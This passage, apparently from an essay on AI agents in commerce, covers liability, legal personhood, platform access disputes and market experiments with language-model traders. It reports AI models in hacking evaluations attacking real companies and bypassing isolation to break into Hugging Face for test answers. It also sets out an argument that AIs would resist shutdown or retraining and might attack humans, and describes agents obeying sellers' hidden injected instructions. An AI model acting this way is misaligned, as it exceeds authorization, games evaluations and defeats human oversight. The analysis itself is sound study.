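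Courts may also have to decide whose knowledge counts when a program makes a contract. In 2017 a fault on the Singapore exchange Quoine led to automated sales of the cryptocurrency ether at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and the seller, B2C2, sued. A buyer who makes a serious mistake can sometimes escape a contract if the seller knew about the mistake. In 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal applied this rule by asking what B2C2's programmer had known when he wrote the software, and it ruled for B2C2. The court could reason this way because the program did exactly what its code specified. People who deploy a language model can't say in advance what price it will offer, so its programmer's knowledge would be much less useful to a court.

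British financial regulators regard liability for AI agents' transactions as an open question. In a 2026 speech on AI agents that make payments, a Deputy Governor of the Bank of England said the biggest issues include how to settle disputes and who should bear the loss from erroneous or fraudulent transactions (quoted in Berchem, *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*).

### The judgment-proof problem

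Identifying the right party does not help a victim if that party cannot pay. In 1986 the economist Steven Shavell showed that being unable to pay also weakens a party's incentive to prevent harm. He called this the judgment-proof problem.

Suppose a firm's agent has a 10% chance of causing £1 million of damage this year, and a £20,000 safety check would cut the chance to 1%. The check prevents £90,000 of expected damage, so it is well worth buying. A rich firm that must pay for all the damage will buy it. A firm with only £100,000 in assets can lose no more than that, so the check would save it about £9,000, which is less than its price, and the firm will skip it. The firm would need about £222,000 in assets for the check to be worth buying. If it were liable only when it had skipped the check, £200,000 would be enough, because buying the check would remove the liability entirely.

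An operator can also get below the threshold on purpose. With £1 million, it could set up ten companies, each holding £100,000 and running one agent. No single accident could then cost it more than £100,000, so the check would not be worth buying for any agent. The owner of a New York taxi fleet did something similar in the 1960s, with ten companies that had two cabs each. In 1966 the state's highest court held that this arrangement alone did not make him personally liable. The strategy is even cheaper with software agents, because copying an agent costs far less than buying a cab.

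Cryptocurrency adds another difficulty, because whoever has the secret key to a wallet controls the money. A court can order a person to hand over the key and jail her if she refuses. If only a program holds the key, there is nobody to jail, and the program can move the money before anyone files a lawsuit. Some remedies remain. The companies that issue the main dollar-backed tokens can freeze them, exchanges can refuse to convert coins, and the agent has to pay somebody for computing power. But Bitcoin has no issuer that could freeze it, and the other remedies depend on companies that may be in different countries.

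A sanction also has to matter to whoever controls the behaviour. A fine changes what an AI agent does only if the agent's objective gives weight to money, and deleting one copy achieves little if another keeps running. For now, penalties have to work through people. A user can set a spending limit or switch to a better agent, and a developer can retrain the model. If the delegation gap comes from training, penalising users mostly leads them to stop using agents.

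An agent can place thousands of orders in an hour, but a lawsuit over one of them may take more than a year. Card companies can reverse a disputed payment faster, though still in weeks. Setting money aside in advance therefore makes sense, for example in a deposit that the principal forfeits if the agent cheats, or an escrow account that pays the seller on delivery. Software can run these arrangements quickly when a machine can check the facts, such as whether a file has arrived, but it is much less able to judge whether a sofa is as comfortable as described.

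### Whether agents respect ownership unprompted

Most people leave other people's property alone without thinking about the courts. If AI agents did the same, weak enforcement would matter less. The most direct evidence is discouraging. In tests of hacking ability, AI models entered real companies' systems.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributed the incidents mainly to operational failure. The company had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In September 2026, after a longer investigation, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and disclosed a fourth incident. One model had recognized that its target was a real company but attacked anyway because it assumed the exercise included that company. Another repeatedly explained away signs that its surroundings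 were real. A third stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but continued in most reruns.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a case with no such misconfiguration. The company's models bypassed the controls that isolated them and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face to find the answers to their test. One agent carried on after describing the access in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized".

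All these models had been told to break into something and were running with reduced safeguards, so the incidents are weak evidence about how an agent would behave when making an ordinary purchase. They are better evidence that an agent can notice a sign of ownership and still put its task first. Clear signals do help, since the model went ahead much less often when Anthropic reran the case of the real company with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. In a simulated version of the most serious case, newer models took severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for the model in the original incident.

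The incidents also show how hard it can be to identify a party. Anthropic had reached two of the three organizations in its first report, and neither had noticed the intrusion. They learned whom to hold responsible because Anthropic looked for the break-ins and told them.

### Registration and legal personhood

Hadfield and Koh argue that AI agents need the kind of legal identity that states created for people. The Qin dynasty imposed surnames in the fourth century BCE to help it tax and conscript its subjects. In ancient Athens, land ownership and access to the courts depended on citizenship, which required registration in a village unit. Modern companies must register with a state before they can use its courts.

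The law could let an agent make contracts only if it is registered to a person or company that answers for everything it does. Victims would then always know whom to hold responsible. But as Hadfield and Koh point out, the law rarely holds people liable for acts they could neither foresee nor prevent, and even strict product liability has exceptions for such cases. The registered owner might also be a company with no assets to pay damages, so registration would work much better alongside compulsory insurance or a deposit, which are standard remedies for this "judgment-proof" problem.

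The other possibility they describe is to make the agent itself a legal person, as the law did with the corporation. It could sue and be sued in its own name, and a court could seize its assets, so a victim would not have to prove which human was at fault. Unless the agent had to hold a minimum level of assets, though, this could make Shavell's problem worse, because a principal could have an agent with few assets take risks, then collect the profits before anybody sued. A court also couldn't disqualify the agent's directors, as it can a company's, because the agent has none.

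Copying makes both versions harder. If a copy does not inherit the original's debts, an agent can escape them by copying itself. If it does, the register has to track every copy. Hadfield and Koh ask whether one breach, perhaps accidental, should put an agent on a permanent blacklist, and warn that agents might be able to erase or falsify their records.

### Strict liability for principals

A simpler proposal is to make principals pay for any harm their agents cause, even if the principals were careful. The victim would not have to prove what went wrong inside a model. Principals would also have a reason to consider whether to use an agent at all, and how carefully to supervise it. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, imposes similar liability on software makers when a defect causes injury, damage to property or loss of data. It does not cover purely financial loss,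 which is the usual result of a bad bargain.

Coase argued that making a railway pay for all the crops its trains burn can increase the damage. Suppose a second daily train provides services worth $100, costs $50 to run and burns $60 worth of crops. If the railway does not have to pay for the crops, it will run the train and leave society $10 worse off. But if it always pays, farmers get the same money whether their crops burn or reach the market, so they plant more beside the track and more burns. Similarly, a hotel that could always recover its losses from an agent's principal would have little reason to fix a booking page that confuses agents. Courts can reduce the damages awarded to careless victims, but that brings back some of the inquiry into fault that strict liability avoids.

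The principal may also be the wrong person to pay. In 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. This is usually the user if a missing spending limit caused the accident, but it is the developer if the cause was a flaw in training. Some harms would cost more than a developer could pay. The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts award punitive damages in smaller cases where a much larger disaster could easily have happened, so that developers pay for the risk before such a disaster occurs.

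### Rights for the AIs themselves

Salib and Goldstein consider future AI systems that pursue goals of their own, and that have some chance of defeating humans but no certainty of it. The law treats AI systems as property, so a company may shut down or retrain any system whose goals it dislikes. A capable system would have reason to resist, and governments would have reason to help the company. They represent the resulting standoff with illustrative payoffs:

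| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| **Humans leave AIs alone** | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the AIs attack, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If the AIs hold back, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. The AIs face the same choice, so both sides attack and end up with 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each.

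Threats of punishment do not help, because the AIs already expect humans to shut them down. A contract not to fight does not help either, because a war may leave no court to enforce it. Giving the AIs a right not to be shut down, while leaving humans free to exploit their labour, works only for some payoffs. The AIs must get more than 1,000, or they will attack, and humans must keep more than 3,000, or they would rather leave the AIs alone. The total to share must therefore exceed 4,000, so 5,000 is enough but 3,999 is not.

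Salib and Goldstein therefore propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damage. Each trade would be small enough for a court to enforce, and each side would gain 3 from it, as in the sale described earlier. After 1,667 trades, each side would have gained more than the 5,000 available from a one-sided attack. The AIs would also have property they could lose, so ordinary fines could begin to deter them.

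Attacking is still the best response to an attack, so peace is not the only stable outcome. Suppose each side must decide at the start whether to attack or to trade throughout. If trade is worth 5,001, trading is the better choice only when the other side's chance of attacking is below about 0.1%. If trade is worth 6,000, the limit rises to 50%, and at 10,000 it is about 83%. Salib and Goldstein expect the gains from trade to be very large, and suggest granting rights early to signal that humans intend to cooperate.

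A more serious weakness is that the model gives an attacker the same total however late it attacks, as if attacking wiped out its past profits. In Salib and Goldstein's three-round example, steady cooperation earns 12, while a one-sided attack earns 10 whenever it comes. But a side that kept the 8 it had earned in the first two rounds would finish with 18 by attacking in the third. Only future trade gives that side a reason not to attack, so both sides have to expect trade to continue for a long time.

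They also leave out discounting, and say that it would generally just increase the number of trades needed for peace. This is true only if the discount is small. If each trade counts for 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, which is less than the gain from attacking. With billions of trades a year, the discount on each would be tiny, so impatience is probably a smaller threat to peace than the prospect that trade will end.

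Rights could also make an eventual conflict more dangerous by letting AIs accumulate wealth. Salib and Goldstein reply that in their model conflict is practically certain without rights, so at worst rights delay it. They acknowledge that a delayed conflict could be harder for humans to win. They would forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight or to invest in weapons, and would deny them any right to reproduce. Their reply depends heavily on the assumption that humans and AIs start in a prisoner's dilemma, and they accept that the starting position could be a different game. If humans and AIs would have lived peacefully without these rights, letting AIs accumulate wealth might add to the danger.

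### What humans would have to sell

Salib and Goldstein accept that AIs would lose their incentive to keep the peace if humans had nothing valuable to offer. Humans may stay better at some tasks for a while, but their long-run argument rests on comparative advantage. In their example, Alice is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs an hour and charges $300. Alice hires Betty because her own half-hour is worth $500. Likewise, an AI that was better than people at everything might pay them to maintain its servers, to free its computing power for something it valued more.

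But Alice cannot copy herself. If she could run a copy for $20 an hour, the tax return would cost her $10, and Betty could charge no more than that. Salib and Goldstein answer that copies need chips and electricity, which may remain scarce. But then the cost of computing limits human wages, because no AI would pay a person more than it would cost to do the same job itself. Comparative advantage could still make some trade worthwhile, but that trade might not pay people enough to live on.

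Whether an AI would do better to hire people or take their resources depends largely on which resource is scarce. People do not need advanced chips to survive, so an AI short of chips could gain by hiring people. But people do need energy, and Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI short of energy would do better to take the power supply for itself and let humans starve.

Humans might instead live on rent from land, power stations and data centres, which would keep them comfortable as long as AIs respected their ownership. But if AIs respected ownership only for the sake of future gains from trade, an AI that no longer needed human work and could seize those assets with little effort or risk would have no reason to keep paying rent.

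## Exit: being able to leave a bad partner, platform or rule

A customer who can't afford to sue a bad supplier may still be able to leave it. Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* contrasts this option, exit, with voice, which means complaining, voting or organizing to change a firm, school or state that is getting worse.

Exit protects the person who leaves. An employer can't push a worker's pay far below £600 a week if she could earn that next door. Exit also gives firms a reason to treat people well, which helps those who never think of leaving. If a restaurant loses some diners when its food gets worse, the owner has a reason to improve it, which also benefits the regulars who stayed.

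This second benefit is weaker when a firm can tell who is likely to leave. British home and motor insurers could tell, because customers who renewed year after year had shown they rarely shopped around. Insurers charged them more than new customers until the FCA banned the practice in 2022. Shops that recognize AI agents could similarly offer them low prices and charge everyone else more.

Exit can also weaken voice. Hirschman's starting point was the Nigerian railways, which stayed bad even though lorries were taking their freight. The customers who would have complained loudest were the first to leave, and public money covered the losses. He thought exit worked best with a mix of alert customers, who warn the firm by leaving, and inert ones, who keep it in business while it improves.

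In 1956 the economist Charles Tiebout applied the idea of exit to local government. If families choose a town for its taxes and services, each town attracts people who want what it provides, without anybody having to vote. Tiebout assumed that:

- people can move freely, and know what every town offers;
- there are many towns;
- people live on dividends, so no job ties them to a place;
- no town's services help or harm its neighbours;
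- each town has an ideal size, and tries to attract residents if it is below it.

Online platforms are a bit like Tiebout's towns, because each sets its own rules on fees, refunds and rankings. AI agents fit his assumptions about mobility and knowledge better than families do, because they have no job or school to leave and can read every platform's terms in minutes. But there are only a few large platforms, and the choice of rules often affects outsiders. Shipowners, for example, have long registered ships in countries whose rules suit them. An agent's operator might likewise choose the jurisdiction where victims would find it hardest to sue.

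### What keeps people from leaving

The simplest obstacle is a switching cost. If changing supplier takes £30 worth of time and trouble, a customer choosing a one-year contract benefits from switching only if the current supplier would be more than £30 worse than a rival over the year. Until 1993, an American business that changed phone company lost its toll-free number. The economist Brian Viard found that as the 1993 change approached, AT&T cut its margins on contracts that included these numbers.

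Another obstacle is a network effect, which makes a service more valuable as more people use it. Everyone on a messaging app might prefer a particular rival, but the first person to switch would have nobody to talk to there.

The economist Brian Arthur showed in 1989 how network effects can produce lock-in. Suppose half of all buyers value technology A at £10 and B at £7, and the other half value A at £7 and B at £10. Each purchase of a technology adds 10p to its value for later buyers. If buyers arrive in random order and A happens to get more than 30 buyers ahead, even those who would otherwise prefer B choose A, so nobody chooses B again. Arthur also showed that the winning technology may be worse in the long run than the one it beat would have been.

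In 1985 Paul David argued that the QWERTY keyboard had survived because typists and manufacturers had already committed to it. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that the evidence for the rival Dvorak keyboard's superiority was poor. They were probably right about the keyboard, but Arthur's model doesn't depend on this example.

### How agents could make leaving cheap

AI agents could weaken all of these obstacles. Much of the trouble of switching is the time spent comparing offers and filling in forms, which an agent can do cheaply. If the £30 of trouble falls to £1, a supplier can be only £1 worse than its rivals before it loses the customer. A household with 20 such contracts could be losing up to £600 a year without an agent, and up to £20 with one.

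Network effects matter less to someone who can use every network at once. In Arthur's model, each buyer chooses only one technology. But a seller's agent could list a bicycle on ten marketplaces and a buyer's agent could search all ten, so neither would need to go where everybody else goes. An agent can also move information between two websites by reading one and typing into the other, without waiting for the companies to agree on a format.

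AI agents might also make it easier to voice complaints. A person who stops going to a restaurant rarely writes to explain why, but her agent could send a precise complaint to every supplier it drops.

This optimistic case has two economic limits. First, leaving is only worth as much as the best alternative. In the late 2010s, several British companies automatically moved households to cheaper energy deals, but when wholesale prices soared in 2021 and suppliers withdrew those deals, the companies had nothing to switch them to. Second, if every customer has an alert agent, Hirschman's inert customers disappear, and a restaurant with a sick cook might lose all its trade before she recovers.

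It is also unclear how thoroughly agents compare offers. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* describes a simulated market in which agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses, such as restaurants. A customer's gain was the value of what they got minus what they paid. With a realistic search tool, GPT-5 came close to the best possible result. But when the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, most models still contacted only a few businesses, and customers gained less with every model. Their total gain fell from about 2,000 to 1,400 with GPT-5, and from 1,800 to 600 with Claude Sonnet 4.

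In another test, five of the six models accepted the first offer they received at least 80% of the time. Accepting the first offer rewards sellers for answering quickly rather than for offering a good deal. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well search better.

### Changing agents

Suppose Ann's shopping agent has learned that she is allergic to nuts, hates aisle seats and returned her last two coffee machines. She can ask it for a list of these facts and give that list to a new agent. The provider's inferences from her behaviour are harder to move. EU law gives people a right to take their data elsewhere, but regulators' guidance limits this right to data they supplied or generated by using the service, and excludes the company's inferences from that data.

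Ann would also have to reconnect her accounts. Meta says its agent Muse keeps the details users share in secure storage, where Muse can use them without seeing them. A rival agent would need its own access to every shop and bank she uses. Setting that up might take an afternoon, so switching is fairly easy for now, but it gets harder with each account she connects.

A bigger obstacle may be that nobody prompts Ann to switch. An agent that compares phone contracts every night has no obvious reason to compare itself with rival agents, and its provider would lose money if it did. She would have to compare agents herself, or pay someone independent to do it.

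MIT Sloan's *Who will own the AI agent economy?* describes Project NANDA, an attempt to keep such choices open. The project, led by Ramesh Raskar of MIT, works on shared systems for identifying agents, finding them and letting them deal with one another. Raskar compares AI today to the mainframe era and expects a shift like the one to personal computers, with everyone owning an agent. But many people who owned personal computers were still locked in to Microsoft Windows because the programs they needed ran only on it.

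### Being shut out of a platform

Microsoft researchers describe several possible agent markets, including open ones, where any customer's agent can deal with any business's agent, and "walled gardens", where a company tightly controls which agents can interact. Shared protocols make open markets easier to build. Google's Agent Payments Protocol lets a user sign a digital instruction, such as permission to spend up to £80 on shoes, that the shop and the bank can check. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, gives shops a standard way to take orders from agents. Neither protocol requires a shop to accept orders from agents.

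Security is one argument for walled gardens. When sellers in Microsoft's simulation sent messages containing hidden instructions to customers' agents, the agents running on GPT-4o sent all their payments to those sellers. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every such attack, so better agents might provide the same protection without a walled garden.

The main legal dispute concerns Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Comet's assistant can shop inside a user's Amazon account. In *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), Amazon accused Perplexity of covert intrusion and of refusing to be open about its agent. Amazon then sued under federal and Californian hacking laws. According to the law firm Jones Day (2026), Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a rival product that undermined its advertising and upselling. In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to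 keep its agents out of Amazon's systems, but the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals suspended the order while it considered the case.

On 4 August the appeals court threw the order out. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the decision depended on how Comet works. The assistant takes screenshots on the shopper's own computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site but never contact Amazon's servers directly. The judges concluded that it was the shopper who entered Amazon's site, using the assistant as a tool, so Amazon was unlikely to win under the hacking laws. They added that blocking Perplexity "would impair consumer choice" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, but on 10 September the court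 left the ruling in place.

The ruling protects agents less than it may seem to. The court judged only who was likely to win. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that an agent might still break the hacking laws if its maker's servers contact a shop directly. A footnote in the opinion, included in McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), also leaves Amazon free to control access through its terms of service.

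Amazon has since begun to rely on those terms. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon began blocking Muse on 20 September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. The next day, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

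Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' passwords. Meta says Muse cannot see the passwords. Amazon also argues that an app should respect a business's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps should with restaurants. But Amazon has commercial reasons to block Muse as well. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) describes a wider fight over who controls the relationship with the customer. Amazon has its own agent, "Buy for Me", which buys from other retailers. It has also signalled that it may work with outside agents in future, according to *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand* (PYMNTS).

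Refusing to deal with someone is a form of exit, so both sides can appeal to the freedom to leave. A corner shop that turns agents away does shoppers little harm because there are other shops, but Amazon's refusal harms them more. Its terms of service also bind its customers, who stand to lose more than a software supplier they could replace. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that Amazon at first suspended the accounts of customers who used the agent, then reversed the suspensions. A customer who risks losing her account may give up her agent instead.

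But one platform's block has not shut agents out of online shopping. Muse still led Forter's count of agent orders two months after the block began.

### Declining to use agents at all

A firm is legally free not to use AI agents, but it may lose business to competitors that do. Suppose two travel companies each earn £10 million a year. An AI agent that serves customers day and night would cost £3 million a year, including supervision and mistakes. If only one company uses an agent, it takes £5 million of business from the other. If both do, they split the customers as before, and each earns £3 million a year less than if neither had used one.

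| Profits in £ million | Second company stays out | Second company adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **First company stays out** | 10 each | First 5, second 12 |
| **First company adopts** | First 12, second 5 | 7 each |

If the second company stays out, the first earns 12 by adopting and 10 by staying out. If the second adopts, the first earns 7 by adopting and 5 by staying out. Each company therefore earns more by adopting, whatever the other does, so both adopt and earn 7 each. They would have earned 10 each if both had stayed out.

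In this example, adoption pays whenever the business won exceeds the cost of the agent. If an adopter could take only £2 million of business, neither company would adopt. Cheaper agents make adoption more likely but less harmful to the companies. If each agent cost £500,000, both companies would adopt and each would lose only that amount.

The table also leaves out customers. If they value round-the-clock service at more than the £6 million that the two companies lose, adoption is good overall. Firms often regret competition that helps their customers. The outcome is worse when people compete for a fixed prize. If every job applicant uses an agent to send hundreds of applications, there are no more jobs than before, employers have far more to read, and anyone who applies by hand is easy to overlook.

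A similar trap could lead companies to drop human supervision. If a company saves £2 million by no longer having staff approve its agent's decisions, and the resulting mistakes mostly hurt other people, its rivals will feel pressure to do the same. People could gradually lose influence this way without anybody choosing it. This has not gone far in British finance, where hardly any surveyed firms let agents work with little human involvement.

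No single company can escape this trap by abstaining, so the remedy has to come through voice rather than exit. A law that requires human approval for certain decisions puts the burden on every company at once, so companies don't lose customers by complying unless some of their rivals are outside its jurisdiction.

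## Price feedback and the market rules that make simple traders efficient

People find it easier to leave a bad supplier when they can see what the alternatives cost. A trader can learn from a price roughly what other people would give up for one more unit, and she only has to compare that with what the unit is worth to her. Prices also create feedback, because traders' responses to a price change it. In Hayek's tin market, manufacturers who use less tin when its price rises also hold the price down a little.

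It is less clear how clever traders have to be. The proof of the first welfare theorem assumes that everyone picks the best bundle they can afford, which few people can do. But in some markets, traders who choose prices at random do about as well as people.

### The double auction

In 1948 the economist Edward Chamberlin published the results of markets that he had run in his classroom. Students met at random, haggled in pairs and traded if they could agree. Prices jumped around, and the students missed many of the possible gains. In 1962 Vernon Smith published similar experiments in which he had made every offer public, as on a stock exchange. He used what economists now call a continuous double auction:

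- Any buyer can announce a bid at any time, and any seller can announce an asking price (an "ask").
- A new bid must be higher than the best bid so far, and a new ask must be lower than the best ask so far.
- As soon as a bid and an ask meet or cross, those two traders exchange one unit at whichever of the two prices came first.

Duffy (2006), in *Agent-Based Models and Human Subject Experiments*, describes one of Smith's sessions. Each of 11 buyers had a private value for one unit, and each of 11 sellers had a private cost. The values and costs ran from $0.75 to $3.25, so supply equalled demand at a price of $2, with six trades. No trader knew anyone else's value or cost. In the first of five rounds, the traders made five trades at an average of $1.80. From the third round onward, the average price stayed within three cents of $2. Later experimenters got the same result many times, even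 with three to five traders on each side.

### Traders with zero intelligence

After the stock market crash of 1987, which many people blamed on computerized trading, Shyam Sunder began teaching a course on trading programs. His students wrote programs to trade in a double auction, then asked him to enter one of his own. Sunder (2023) recalls in *The importance of structural rationality* that he and Dhananjay Gode wrote a single line of code. Each seller's program picked a random price between its cost and $200, and each buyer's program picked one between zero and its value. The programs had no memory and did not learn. They did so well that Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a bug.

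In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) compared these programs with students and with a second set of programs that could bid anything up to $200, even at a loss. They used five patterns of supply and demand, usually with 12 traders. They measured efficiency as the traders' total profit divided by the largest total possible.

| Traders | Average efficiency |
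|---|---|
| Random bids, losses allowed | 78.3% |
| Random bids, no losses allowed | 98.7% |
| People | 97.6% |

Gode and Sunder concluded that a double auction's efficiency comes mostly from its rules and very little from the traders' intelligence or motives.

For example, suppose Ann, Ben and Cara each want a crate of oranges, which they value at £10, £8 and £5. Dan and Eve each have one crate, at a cost of £2 and £4. The group's total gain is largest if Ann and Ben buy the crates, because they value them at £18 in total and the crates cost £6, a gain of £12.

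To keep the arithmetic short, let everybody name a price at the same moment. Buyers choose at random between zero and their value, and sellers between their cost and £10. If the highest bid is at least as high as the lowest ask, those two traders exchange a crate at the halfway price and leave. The rest try again until both crates have gone. One run might go like this:

| Turn | Ann bids | Ben bids | Cara bids | Dan asks | Eve asks | Result |
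|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £6 | £3 | £4 | £5 | £9 | Ann buys from Dan at £5.50 |
| 2 | – | £5 | £2 | – | £7 | No trade |
| 3 | – | £7 | £4 | – | £6 | Ben buys from Eve at £6.50 |

The traders gain the full £12 here. They gain less only if Cara gets a crate. She never bids more than £5, and to get a crate she has to outbid every other remaining buyer while a seller asks for less than her bid. Over all possible bids, there is an 88% chance that Ann and Ben buy, a 9% chance that Ann and Cara buy, for a gain of £9, and a 3% chance that Ben and Cara buy, for a gain of £7. The average gain is £11.59, or 97% of the maximum.

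Now suppose everybody picks a price between zero and £10, whatever the crate is worth to them. The three buyers bid alike, so each pair is equally likely to get the crates. The average gain falls to £9.33, or 78%.

Sunder lists three ways in which a market can waste gains: people make trades that lose money, they fail to agree on trades that would be profitable, or the wrong people trade. The ban on losses prevents the first. Repeated turns make the second unlikely, as in Eve's sale to Ben. The third happens when Cara gets a crate, but the rule that the best price trades first makes it rare. Sunder also reports a harder case, in which one buyer and one seller should trade and an unlimited number of others should not. Random traders still capture at least about 80% of the gains on average, because the more damage an outsider would do by trading, the less likely that outsider is to win.

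### How much the rules do by themselves

Gode and Sunder treated the ban on losses as part of the market's discipline. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that no real market has such a rule. An exchange can check that a buyer has the money, but it has no information about what the goods are worth to her and no reason to seek it. They conclude that the ban describes the traders' own good sense. This seems right. The auction rules for the oranges were the same both times, and the gains fell from 97% to 78% because the buyers stopped considering what a crate was worth to them.

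So the rules can make up for a lack of strategy, but traders still have to recognize a bad deal. An AI agent can do this only if it knows what its principal would pay. If Cara's agent wrongly believes that a crate is worth £10 to her, it will bid like Ann's without noticing its losses.

Gjerstad and Shachat also deny that prices converged. In a typical round, the standard deviation of prices was 8.53 with random traders and 1.70 with people. Random traders' prices settle somewhat within a round because the traders with the most to gain tend to trade first and leave. But these traders have no memory, so prices in the next round are just as erratic.

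*Zero is Not Enough* (Cliff and Bruten, 1997) showed that even the average price among random traders can be far from equilibrium when supply and demand are not roughly mirror images of each other. Suppose every seller has a cost of £50 and there are more sellers than buyers. Competition should push the price down to £50, but random sellers ask anything from £50 upwards, so the average price must be higher. Of the four patterns of supply and demand Cliff and Bruten tried, random traders' prices approached equilibrium in only one, the kind Gode and Sunder had used. Cliff and Bruten fixed most of the problem with traders that had a target profit margin and adjusted it after watching recent offers, which takes only a little intelligence.

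Random traders also need to know their own values and costs, and these must not depend on what others do. Duffy describes experiments without these advantages. In one, sellers had to pay a large cost to take part, and whether this was worthwhile depended on how many others did so. People did much worse than in the standard auction, and random traders did much worse than people. In another, new supply and demand replaced every unit sold, and prices converged when people traded but not when random traders did. The value of a share or house to a buyer also depends partly on what someone else will pay later. People trading such assets in experiments regularly produce bubbles, even in a double auction.

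### Language models in Smith's auction

AI agents might do at least as well as Gode and Sunder's programs, since they understand far more. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated Smith's experiment with language models, using the same 22 values and costs. The researchers told each agent to maximize its profit and ran ten markets with each of three models. In each round, software picked one agent at a time to make an offer, up to 300 times. The table gives averages over each model's ten markets. Price dispersion is the typical distance of prices from $2, as a percentage of $2.

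| Traders | Trades in round 5 | Price dispersion, round 1 | Price dispersion, round 5 | Efficiency, worst to best round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | 27.6% | 11.7% | 79–91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | 24.7% | 28.1% | 58–83% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | 20.1% | 15.6% | 36–67% |
| People (Smith, 1962) | 6 | 11.8% | 3.5% | not given |

None of the three models matched people, but the smallest came closest. The agents mostly improved on the best offer by one cent at a time, to keep as much profit as possible. If the best bid is $1 and the best ask is $3, closing the gap this way takes 200 offers, while a random trader often closes it by accident with a single offer. GPT-5.4 waited the longest, usually until the gap had almost disappeared, so many rounds ended with profitable trades still undone.

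The limit of 300 turns explains part of this result, and Struski and colleagues accept that GPT-5.4 might have traded more with more time. But many real markets have deadlines too. A minimum step of ten cents would close the same gap in 20 offers, and stock exchanges already set minimum steps. Selection might also help. An agent that rarely trades earns little, so a system that selects agents by wealth, as Economy of Minds does, might remove the stubborn ones.

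These results also make it harder to infer collusion from prices. Economists usually treat prices above the competitive level as a sign that sellers are holding back from competing. Struski and colleagues point out that this inference assumes honest traders would have reached the competitive price, and their agents often failed to reach it even when there was no sign of a conspiracy.

Language models do better than people in at least one setting. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reports experiments in which models traded a kind of asset that people often bid up into a bubble. The models mostly traded close to the asset's underlying value and seldom produced a boom and crash. Patience and calculation help when traders are at risk of getting overexcited, but can hurt when they must close a deal in time to gain from it.

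### When nobody can see the best offer

Most shopping doesn't happen in a double auction. In Magentic Marketplace, Microsoft's simulated market of restaurants and contractors, each customer's agent exchanges private messages with the businesses it contacts, and no public list shows the best offer so far. This makes it more like Chamberlin's classroom market, where students bargained privately, than Smith's, where they called out bids and offers for everyone to hear.

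In the simulation, a meal that meets all of a customer's requirements is worth twice the average price of its dishes, and any other meal is worth nothing. If the dishes cost $11 on average, a customer who pays $11 gains $11 when the meal meets her requirements, but loses $11 if the restaurant lacks the outdoor seating she asked for.

The agents usually took the first offer and almost never the third, and Microsoft's researchers estimated that answering first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The advantage was smallest, at about 4.5-fold, when GPT-4.1 hired contractors. It took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%.

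Taking the first offer harms the customer only if a better one would have arrived a moment later. The researchers suspect that this is partly why customers gained less when their agents saw more search results. And if a faster computer server wins a restaurant more customers than a cheaper menu does, its price no longer carries much information.

These experiments used invented customers and businesses, and the all-or-nothing scoring probably exaggerates the harm from a hasty choice. Neither side could learn from earlier purchases, so a restaurant that disappointed people did not lose its reputation. The models were also fairly old, but *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), which measures how large a price increase a seller can offset with a marketing message aimed at AI shoppers, still finds a strong bias towards options that come first. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of what AI booking agents prefer,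 checks that the order of the options doesn't decide each model's choice before drawing any conclusion about its preferences.

A market's rules could make this bias toward the first offer harmless. The platform could collect offers for a minute, discard those that don't meet the customer's requirements and list the rest with the cheapest first. An agent that always took the first offer would then get the cheapest suitable one. The double auction similarly lets the best price trade first. Sorting offers works less well when they differ in ways that are hard to rank, such as the quality of a builder's work.

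### Do agents invent money or prices?

If agents could create good market rules themselves, nobody else would need to supply the rules. The economist Alex Imas and the essayist Rohit Krishnan tested a simple version of this idea. Each language-model agent started with one good and had to obtain a different one, acting once per round. It succeeded if it ended up with the good it needed.

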